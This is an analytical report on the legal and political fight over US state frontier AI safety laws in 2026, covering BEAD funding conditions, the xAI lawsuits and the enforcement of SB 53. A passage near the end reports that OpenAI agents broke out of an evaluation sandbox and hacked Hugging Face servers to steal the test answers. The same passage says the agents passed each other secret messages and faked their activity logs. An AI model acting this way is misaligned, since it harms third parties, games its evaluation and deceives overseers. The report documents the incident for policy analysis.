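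California has almost no coercion claim, because it would lose a smaller share of its budget than South Dakota did. West Virginia would lose more than five times South Dakota's share, but little more than a quarter of the share in *NFIB*. It would also lose the money only once, whereas Medicaid pays out every year. Bullock thought the BEAD threat was arguably coercive, but McGrail's numbers make that hard to believe. West Virginia could reply that the Court in *NFIB* also objected to using an existing program to force states into a new policy. That argument has some merit, but South Dakota lost in *Dole* even though the highway money had nothing to do with selling alcohol either.

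Losing the money would hurt West Virginia more than California, though of the two only California has a frontier AI safety law to defend. West Virginia, with fewer than two million people, would lose more than $300 per person, while California would lose about $12 per person.

### The ruling on immigration conditions

The closest precedent for section 5 is a dispute over transportation money. In 2025 the Transportation Department told states they could receive its grants only if they helped enforce federal immigration law. Twenty states sued on 13 May, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOT Terms and Conditions*. Thompson Grants' *DOT Opts Not To Appeal Permanent Injunction* lists California, Colorado, Illinois and New York among the plaintiffs.

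Judge John McConnell of the federal district court in Rhode Island blocked the condition temporarily in June. He found no "plausible connection" between immigration enforcement and the purposes for which Congress had funded the department, in a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). On 4 November he ruled for the states on three grounds:

- The department had exceeded the authority that Congress gave it.
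- It had acted arbitrarily, in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions.
- It had violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

McConnell wrote that the administration had "blatantly overstepped" its authority, Courthouse News reported. He permanently barred the department from enforcing the condition against the 20 states. He added that Congress could have tried to impose such a condition itself, according to FreightWaves' *Judge rejects DOT's immigration enforcement tie*. That point applies even more strongly to the AI dispute, because Congress did consider tying broadband money to state AI laws in 2025, and the Senate voted it down.

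The government appealed on 2 January 2026 but later asked to drop the appeal, giving no reason in its filing, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Defendants-Appellants’ Assented-To Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal*. The appeals court dismissed the appeal on 23 January. McConnell's ruling is therefore final, but other judges do not have to follow it because no appeals court reviewed it.

### Why a BEAD lawsuit would be harder to win

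States that lost BEAD money could not rely on all the arguments from the transportation case. Section 1702(o) of title 47 of the U.S. Code exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the APA, so states could not claim that the agency acted arbitrarily.

Section 1702(n) is a bigger problem for the states. It sends every challenge to NTIA's BEAD decisions to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold the decision unless it finds corruption, fraud, bias or similar misconduct. Federal courts can cancel a private arbitration award on very similar grounds, but they can also cancel one because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. Congress left that ground out of the BEAD statute, which hurts the states because their best argument is that NTIA would be exceeding its powers.

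The states might answer that a decision outside NTIA's authority is not "made under this section," so the limits in section 1702(n) do not apply. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, but McGrail noted that in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court called this route narrow and refused to allow it where a statute already provided a way to seek review. The states could then say that a review limited to fraud and misconduct gives them no real chance to contest NTIA's authority.

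A constitutional claim looks more promising, since judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress barred courts from hearing such claims. It would also let the states make much the same argument, because if the BEAD statute does not clearly authorize a condition on AI laws, the states did not get the clear notice that *Pennhurst* requires.

| Argument that won the transportation case | Against a loss of BEAD money | Against a loss of other discretionary grants |
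|---|---|---|
| The agency lacked authority | Strong, but section 1702(n) may block it | Depends on the statute behind each grant |
| The agency acted arbitrarily under the APA | Unavailable because of section 1702(o) | Usually available |
| The condition broke the constitutional limits on spending | Probably the safest route into court | Available, with varying strength |

The table suggests that the administration chose its target well in section 5(a) but would have a harder time defending most conditions under section 5(b), where the APA normally applies. Judges have also refused to let the administration end a funding dispute by withdrawing the disputed document. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a general freeze on federal spending, even though the White House had canceled the memo that announced it. "The States are challenging the OMB Directive, not the piece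 of paper," Chief Judge David Barron wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026). That case concerned a freeze rather than a funding condition, so it helps states only if an agency tries to avoid a ruling by withdrawing the document they are challenging.

Congress could also intervene. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that NTIA's restructuring of BEAD was a rule and should have gone to Congress first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New BEAD Rules Subject to Congressional Review, GAO Finds* (2025). A notice excluding states over their AI laws would probably count as a rule too. Both chambers could then vote to cancel it, though Trump could veto the resolution.

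### A year of missed deadlines

NTIA has not yet imposed the condition. Trump gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish both its evaluation of state AI laws and the BEAD notice. On 6 March, Arielle Roth postponed the notice, saying NTIA needed more time to review public comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

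The Commerce Department did not publish its evaluation either, though some websites wrongly state that it did. Andy Jung of TechFreedom confirmed in a post for the Washington Legal Foundation that both documents were still missing on 22 June. There was no public sign of the evaluation in early December. Without it there is no official list of "onerous" laws, so NTIA cannot apply section 5(a) as written, and the FCC's deadline for opening its proceeding has not started to run.

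Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that he would follow the statute "exactly", and in April that he hoped to finish the broadband guidance within two months. At a House hearing on 30 June, Roth said the guidance would come "this summer". When Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked her about the AI condition, Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

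California and Illinois were then the only states whose construction plans NTIA had not approved. Nanette Barragán, another California Democrat, suspected that the agency was punishing Democratic states, which Roth denied. Both states also stood out for regulating frontier AI, but so did New York, whose plan NTIA had already approved. NTIA approved the last plan, Illinois's, in August, a month after Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. That timing is evidence against NTIA secretly tying construction money to state AI laws, though section 5(a) never put that money at risk.

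On 3 September NTIA issued a policy notice allowing states to spend some of the $21 billion on connecting homes and businesses that the earlier bidding had missed. NTIA left other uses, and the exclusion of states with "onerous" AI laws, to later guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). NTIA sent lists of eligible places to every state's broadband office, including those in states with AI laws. Money spent on this new construction reduces the pool that Trump threatened to withhold.

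NTIA admitted the next day that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, then wrote to Lutnick and Roth to demand it (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Their letter shows that the delay has a political downside, because without the guidance even states that have never passed a contentious AI law cannot plan how to use their money.

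### California accepts the money and disputes the terms

In November, California showed how a fight over conditions might go. It accepted the $1.4 billion for construction, although consumer advocates and telecom lawyers feared that the grant's terms would effectively cancel the state's net neutrality law and other telecom rules. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state intended to keep enforcing the law and the other rules, including the "carrier of last resort" rule, which requires a phone company to serve anyone in its area who asks.

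California's utilities commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight, so the two sides could end up in court over what California agreed to.

This dispute was about telecom rules, which are much more closely related to broadband than AI laws are. But it complicates the idea that rich states can simply refuse federal money, because California wanted the grant, though it was tiny compared with the state's budget, and left the argument about terms for later. If NTIA puts an AI condition in a future agreement, California could try the same approach with SB 53. That would be riskier if the agreement expressly required the state to stop enforcing its AI law, because California would struggle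 to argue that such a term was vague.

### Did the threat deter legislators?

A dispute could delay a state's money for years even if the state eventually won, and Bullock thought that prospect alone could discourage some states from passing AI laws.

State legislatures as a whole kept regulating AI. The Associated Press reported in June that states were increasingly doing so. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a December release from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also described state regulation as expanding. New York completed the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315 while the threat was in place.

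But those were the states Bullock thought least likely to give in. By October only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI safety laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The threat may have worked on poorer, more conservative states, or those states may never have wanted such laws.

The Associated Press found that legislators had moved from broad bills to narrower ones. It attributed this to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier bills as too hard on the industry, and some of that resistance came before the order. Colorado, the only state whose law Trump criticized by name, repealed that law in May, but Governor Polis had long disliked it, and xAI had sued over it the month before. NTIA also had not told Colorado how much money it would lose.

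This evidence does not prove whether the funding threat changed any particular bill. Legislators rarely explain why they did not introduce a bill. Better evidence would be a sponsor who publicly cited the risk to broadband money as a reason for changing or dropping a bill, or an official estimate that counted the lost grant as part of a bill's cost. Direct lobbying by the White House would be a separate cause, and could stop a bill even in a state that did not fear losing BEAD money.

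Safety advocates answered the threat mainly with legal argument. McGrail published his analysis in January, before NTIA had committed to a theory, and Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication that covers the program, reported it a few days later. The advocates could do little in court because BEAD grants go to states, which makes the states the natural plaintiffs. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, had threatened a lawsuit as soon as the draft order leaked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026). But until NTIA withholds money or publishes a condition, a state would struggle to show a judge that it has been harmed.

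In Congress, Matsui co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order. She argued that California should not have to choose between its AI laws and money to connect rural communities. Until Congress or a court settles the matter, a legislator in a state like West Virginia has McGrail's reasons to think the condition is unlawful but cannot be sure the money would arrive on time.

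## The lawsuits the federal government joined

While states waited for the Commerce Department's guidance on broadband money, the Justice Department began joining lawsuits over state AI laws. By early December 2026 it had taken part in at least two, in Colorado and Minnesota. Elon Musk's xAI filed both, as well as a third against California that matters more for frontier AI safety laws.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 with a short memo to all Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). She took the unit's purpose and legal grounds from the executive order. Bondi or someone she chose would chair it, with members from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division, and she could add others later. The memo did not list the Civil Rights Division, although that division's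 head later spoke for the department on the Colorado case.

### Can the government sue a state by itself?

The federal government can generally sue a state over its laws. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Justice Department sued Arizona over a state immigration law, and the Supreme Court struck down three of the four disputed sections because they conflicted with federal law. The federal government can sue the state itself, whereas xAI has to sue each state's attorney general by name because states are largely immune from private lawsuits.

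But every plaintiff needs standing, meaning a harm of its own that a court can remedy, and some claims also need a statute that authorizes the suit. Whether the department can meet these requirements depends on its objection to the state law. A state law that conflicts with federal law harms the federal government directly, as in the Arizona case, but there is little federal AI law for a state to conflict with. A claim that a state law obstructs interstate commerce is less certain to qualify. The department could cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the federal government seek an order against railway strikers who were blocking trains and mail. That case involved a physical blockade, though, and a disclosure law obstructs commerce much less obviously.

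Claims about individual rights are the hardest for the government to bring alone, because those rights belong to the people and companies a law affects. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court refused to let the Justice Department sue over police brutality because Congress had not authorized such suits to enforce residents' Fourteenth Amendment rights. With such claims, the department usually has to wait for someone else to sue. It can then try to join the case (intervene) or file a statement of interest, which gives the court its view without making it a party. It intervened in Colorado and filed a statement in Minnesota.

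### xAI's case against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, less than three months before SB 24-205 was due to take effect. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company described AI systems as "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". It made six constitutional claims about free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The speech claim, as summarized in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), was that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would make developers rework their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred.

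The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had little choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to intervene in an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. The Acting Attorney General had signed the certificate, and Weiser did not oppose the motion.

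The department could use this right only because xAI had included an equal protection claim. A suit based only on free speech or interstate commerce would not have qualified. The right probably would not apply to a challenge to SB 53 either, because it covers discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and SB 53 does not classify people by any of these. The department could still ask a judge for permission to join such a case, but the judge could refuse.

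Accounts differ on whether the Task Force or the Civil Rights Division ran the Colorado case. The docket lists the United States and three of its lawyers, but not which division they work for. The department's announcement does not mention the Task Force but quotes the heads of two divisions. Harmeet Dhillon of the Civil Rights Division attacked "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and Brett Shumate of the Civil Division warned that laws like Colorado's threatened national security.

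The use of a civil rights statute suggests that Dhillon's division did much of the work, but Bondi's memo allowed other divisions to help the Task Force, so the case could belong to both the division and the Task Force. Either way, the intervention did what Trump had asked for. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called it the administration's first court action against state AI regulation. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues thought it could encourage challenges to other state AI laws, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that David Sacks defended the intervention in the terms of the order, posting that models should not have to "alter truthful output".

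### The equal protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and courts are especially suspicious of laws that classify people by race. The Justice Department (2026) made two separate arguments in its announcement of the intervention.

The government's first argument was that the duty to prevent disparate impact would press companies to adjust their models until the gaps between groups closed. It wrote in its complaint, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes, that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In the government's view, Colorado was pushing companies to treat people differently by race, which the state itself could rarely do legally.

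*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had racially discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. But the Court decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. In 2015 it allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, while warning that overly broad liability could lead to quotas. Accepting the department's argument in full would endanger those federal laws too. A lender can also narrow a gap without considering race, for instance by dropping an input that does little to predict repayment.

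The second argument was about SB 24-205's exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A hiring tool that favored one race for that purpose would be exempt, while a tool that disfavored the same race would not. This is the better argument, because the difference in treatment is in the law's text. Colorado could reply that the exemption does not make such discrimination legal, since Title VII would still apply to the hiring tool. If a judge found the exemption unconstitutional, striking it might be enough to save the rest of the law.

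### A pause by agreement

No judge has considered either argument. On the day the government joined, xAI and Weiser asked the court to pause the case, and a revised motion soon added the United States. Legislators were already trying to amend SB 24-205. According to the motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, Weiser did not plan to write rules under the law until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until the rules were finished.

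Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, granted the revised motion on 27 April. He wrote that a pause would save the parties money and promote judicial economy, and made no finding on whether the law was constitutional. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) was more accurate than Squire Patton Boggs, which described the law as "effectively frozen" by a magistrate judge's stay. That description could sound like a ruling against the law. Still, Chung's order binds Weiser, who cannot simply change his mind and start an investigation.

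Once Colorado has adopted final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs before the judge rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. Chung did not limit this protection to xAI, and he extended it to any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same session.

Colorado's legislature passed such a law, SB 26-189, in May. xAI will probably have to amend its complaint, because much of it challenges a law that no longer exists. The docket, last updated in mid-November, shows no request for an injunction, and its only entry since April is a lawyer's withdrawal. The same pause therefore applies to the replacement law.

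xAI and the department can claim only part of the credit for the repeal. Governor Polis had wanted to change the law for a long time, and the parties themselves cited the legislature's plans as a reason to wait. The lawsuit may have strengthened the case for a rewrite, but it did not begin the effort.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The second federal filing concerned a very different law, Minnesota's HF 1606, which bans AI tools that "nudify" people by turning ordinary pictures of them into fake nude or sexual images. Legislators passed it in May by a combined vote of 197 to 1. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", CBS News reported. The company asked for an emergency order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order*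 (2026). Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on 31 July.

On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest that cited Trump's order. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an "intimate part" was broader than the federal one and would cover a fake image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool". It also warned that excessive state rules could harm national and economic security, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). But The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* pointed out that the department took no side on whether Frank should block the law.

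The swimming pool example could help xAI, because a law that bans harmless images along with harmful ones is easier to attack on free speech grounds. The example does less to show that federal law preempts Minnesota's. States often prohibit more than Congress does, and a company can obey both laws by following the stricter one.

Frank refused to issue a preliminary injunction on 4 September, so the law stays in force while the case goes on. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026), he wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and doubted that xAI faced an urgent harm, since it had waited nearly three months to sue. He did not decide the free speech question, according to MLex (*xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026).

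The filing is hard to reconcile with Sacks's promise that the administration would leave child-safety laws alone. Minnesota's law also protects adults, but one of its purposes is to stop sexual images of children. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The order's child-safety exception covers only the proposal to Congress and did not stop the department from filing.

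### The California case and compelled speech

xAI filed *xAI v. Bonta* on 29 December 2025, before Bondi had created the Task Force, and the United States is not a party to it. The case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems available to Californians. The law covers small developers as well as large ones and does not address catastrophic risk, so it is not a frontier AI safety law. But a ruling on it could decide how easily companies can challenge SB 53.

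xAI's main argument is that the state is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to talk, and it applies to companies. Courts nevertheless allow many forced disclosures, such as nutrition labels. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explained that a law's fate often depends on which of three tests the judge applies.

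| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the state dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Forced commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

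Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. Judges once applied *Zauderer* to business disclosures almost routinely. That became harder in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centers publish information about their services. The justices held that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since used the decision to challenge disclosure requirements on much less charged subjects, including warnings about chemicals whose cancer risk scientists dispute.

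On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He thought the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help the public compare AI models on the market. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to eliminate certain kinds of bias. Bernal found that the remarks xAI relied on came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing in the law required a company to disclose bias or change its outputs.

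He seemed inclined to call the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he did not use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. Under the stricter *Central Hudson* test, he found it too early to say whether California was asking for more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he saw "a distinct possibility" that the company could win later with better evidence.

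xAI made two other claims. It called the law unconstitutionally vague, and it argued that forced disclosure of trade secrets takes its property without compensation. The Institute for Law & AI thought the property claim might be stronger because AB 2013 covers models that companies released before the law existed. A ruling on either ground would probably do little damage to other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

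The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and on 18 November asked it to reverse Bernal. The court had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### Would SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive the same argument?

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would bind federal trial judges in California, and judges in New York and Illinois might follow it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a stronger purpose than AB 2013, because preventing mass deaths is more pressing than helping customers compare products. But their connection to commerce is weaker, since a customer choosing a chatbot may want to know what data went into it, but few will read a framework on bioweapons before subscribing. If a court decided that a safety framework is not commercial speech, it would apply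 strict scrutiny.

A similar California law required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and on what they were doing about them. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement under strict scrutiny because it made companies "opine on" whether children would see harmful content. SB 53 likewise requires developers to assess a risk and describe their response. The risk is disputed, and the leaked draft of Trump's order called it "purely speculative".

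There are good reasons to treat SB 53 differently. Deciding which content is harmful to children means judging other people's speech, whereas SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. It also lets a developer write its own framework. A company that thinks the danger is small can say so, which means the state isn't forcing it to express the state's opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask for facts about a product and to avoid making companies adopt the government's position on a contested issue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act follow the second piece of advice better than the first.

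Some of their provisions are more likely to survive in court than others. The duty to report accidents to the state mainly requires facts, and governments have long collected such reports in other industries. New York's rule that a large developer must name its owners also mainly requires facts. The assessments of catastrophic risk are the most vulnerable. If a court struck down only those, the incident reports and California's whistleblower protections could remain, and developers could keep publishing frameworks voluntarily, as several did before SB 53. But the states would lose much of their power to hold companies to what they publish.

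Illinois's SB 315 raises another question because a developer will have to publish a summary of its auditor's findings, and an unfavorable audit would make its product look dangerous. Sokhansanj and Arnold observed that judges seem more wary of disclosures that have this effect on a company's own product, though they stressed that this is a pattern in the cases and not a formal rule.

These questions are still hypothetical. No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 appears in coverage of the three xAI cases. The RAISE Act and the main duties in SB 315 have not yet taken effect, so a judge might consider a challenge to either premature. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. xAI published a frontier AI framework, the kind of document SB 53 requires, on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013.

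### The advocates' brief

Safety advocates made their main court filing in the California appeal. On 22 July 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that works on the law of dangerous technologies, filed an amicus brief with 28 other groups and scholars. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Secure AI Project signed it, as did EPIC and several child-safety groups. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and a legal strategist at the Future of Life Institute signed as individuals.

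The brief compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label. It argued that the old definition of commercial speech, which judges developed for advertising, did not suit reports that the law requires companies to write. The signatories cited a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit had already broadened the definition, in a case brought by drug manufacturers. They also disputed xAI's claim that the law would be "economically devastating". Developers already published similar information in the documents that accompany new models, and xAI, recently valued at $250 billion, had remained in business after posting its summary.

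The advocates asked the court to rule that *Zauderer* is the right test, which would make transparency laws other than California's easier to defend. Transformer noted that even the middle test would give companies a stronger basis to sue. Ben Rashkovich, one of the brief's lawyers, warned that repeated requests for injunctions could make laws go in and out of force unpredictably. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation put xAI's chance of winning at "probably pretty low", but thought a win for xAI could close off "a whole avenue of public transparency".

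The ingredient label is a good comparison for training data but a poor one for a safety framework, which describes what a company intends to do about a danger. If the Ninth Circuit upheld AB 2013 only because it helps shoppers, the ruling would do little to help California defend SB 53. The brief partly addresses this by listing interests beyond shopping, such as privacy and keeping images of child abuse out of training data. A ruling that accepted those interests would help California more. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute filed its own brief that day, arguing that the public needs information about AI systems "as both consumers and citizens" (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

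The Colorado docket lists no amicus briefs. Advocates had little time to file any, since the parties agreed to the pause 15 days after xAI sued. SB 24-205 was also not a frontier AI safety law.

### Did the Task Force find little to sue over?

In November 2026 the Justice Department created a second AI task force. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The new task force is meant to pursue people who misuse AI, whereas the January task force is meant to challenge state laws. There is no public sign that the new task force has replaced the January one or taken over its work.

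Bullock predicted "slim pickings" among state laws that conflict with existing federal regulations, and that prediction has held up. The department's equal protection case in Colorado did not rely on such a conflict, and the closest its statement in Minnesota came to alleging one was comparing two definitions. In almost eleven months, the Task Force is not publicly known to have started a lawsuit of its own.

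The small number of cases does not prove that there were few state laws to challenge. Officials may have preferred to wait for the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws, which was still missing. They may also have found it easier to join xAI's cases than to start new ones.

The critics were less prepared for the equal protection argument the department raised in Colorado. Their public statements concentrated on presidential power, interstate commerce and federal grants, but the order also allowed the Task Force to argue that a law was "otherwise unlawful", and the department used that provision. No judge has yet ruled on the merits of the department's arguments against a state AI law, so Brad Carson's prediction that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" remains untested.

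## From passing new laws to defending enacted ones

A frontier AI safety law that survives every court challenge may still achieve little if legislators weaken it, the state hires no one to run it, or companies ignore it because nobody checks. Defending an enacted law can therefore mean opposing efforts to repeal or weaken it, helping the state implement it, monitoring whether companies comply, or keeping officials willing to enforce it. Advocates did some of each in the year after Trump signed the order.

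Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Secure AI Project signed the brief of 22 July 2026 defending California's AB 2013 against xAI. In New York, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, helped prepare the state to implement it. They joined Governor Hochul on 21 September to present the next steps, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself a watchdog over AI companies, did the most visible monitoring. In February it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported.

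Pressure on officials is harder to document because much of it happens in private. One public example came in September, after California's attorney general had announced an investigation into a hack by OpenAI's AI agents. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when". OpenAI had let outside researchers study the incident, but only over an 18-day period and without judging the company's safeguards.

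### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect at the start of January 2026, about three weeks after the order. In its February complaint, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, it should have resolved its questions before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because the law mainly requires a company to follow a safety plan it writes itself and be honest about it. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

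The Midas Project made a more detailed complaint in September. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier had its own precautions. The group looked for these tiers in the documents OpenAI published with its next major models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and found none. It alleged at least three violations in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

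OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different internal document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest possible rating for cyberattacks. That answers part of the complaint, since OpenAI did not hide the hacking risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had recently been warning about. OpenAI may have assigned a tier privately, but that might not be enough, because SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model.

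By early December there was no public sign that the attorney general had sought a penalty under SB 53. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, and bad publicity probably deters a company that large more than the fine would.

The Midas Project could make its case without access to the company because OpenAI had published both the promise and the results, and the group could compare the two documents. Outsiders cannot check the incident reports in the same way because those go to the state.

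### A hack below the reporting threshold

SB 53's incident reporting faced its first serious test after OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in June and July. The agents then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the evaluation's answers. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

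At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and the researchers it had given access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other unauthorized break-ins by their agents, which also fell outside the act.

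Snow had a reasonable basis for his view, since nobody died or was injured. But SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The act exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, but this test measured hacking skill. The state would also have had to find that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which is debatable. A stricter official could at least have asked OpenAI for a report and let the company argue that it did not owe one.

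Seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Advocates responded to the Hugging Face hack by asking for a stronger law. Calvin and Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Wiener believed it would have covered the hack. That is plausible, though an annual audit would not necessarily have caught a flaw in one test. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

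OpenAI also changed its position. By late August it was asking California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company can support a stronger state law for its own reasons, such as to shape the amendments, but the request made it harder to argue that SB 53 was an intolerable burden on the industry.

Researchers outside the campaign groups gave the state the most detailed help with implementing the act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 researchers led by Scott Singer, set out the choices California still faced in November. Officials have to decide how much detail a company's framework needs and how to sort urgent incident reports from routine ones. One of the 13, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

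### New York prepares to enforce the RAISE Act

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting "de facto safety rules" for the country. In January, legislators introduced the amendments she had insisted on, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

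The amendments were a partial defeat for the advocates. The original bill required safeguards against critical harm, but the amended version, like SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. The year's clearest weakening of a frontier AI safety law therefore came from a negotiation with a Democratic governor who supported the law in principle.

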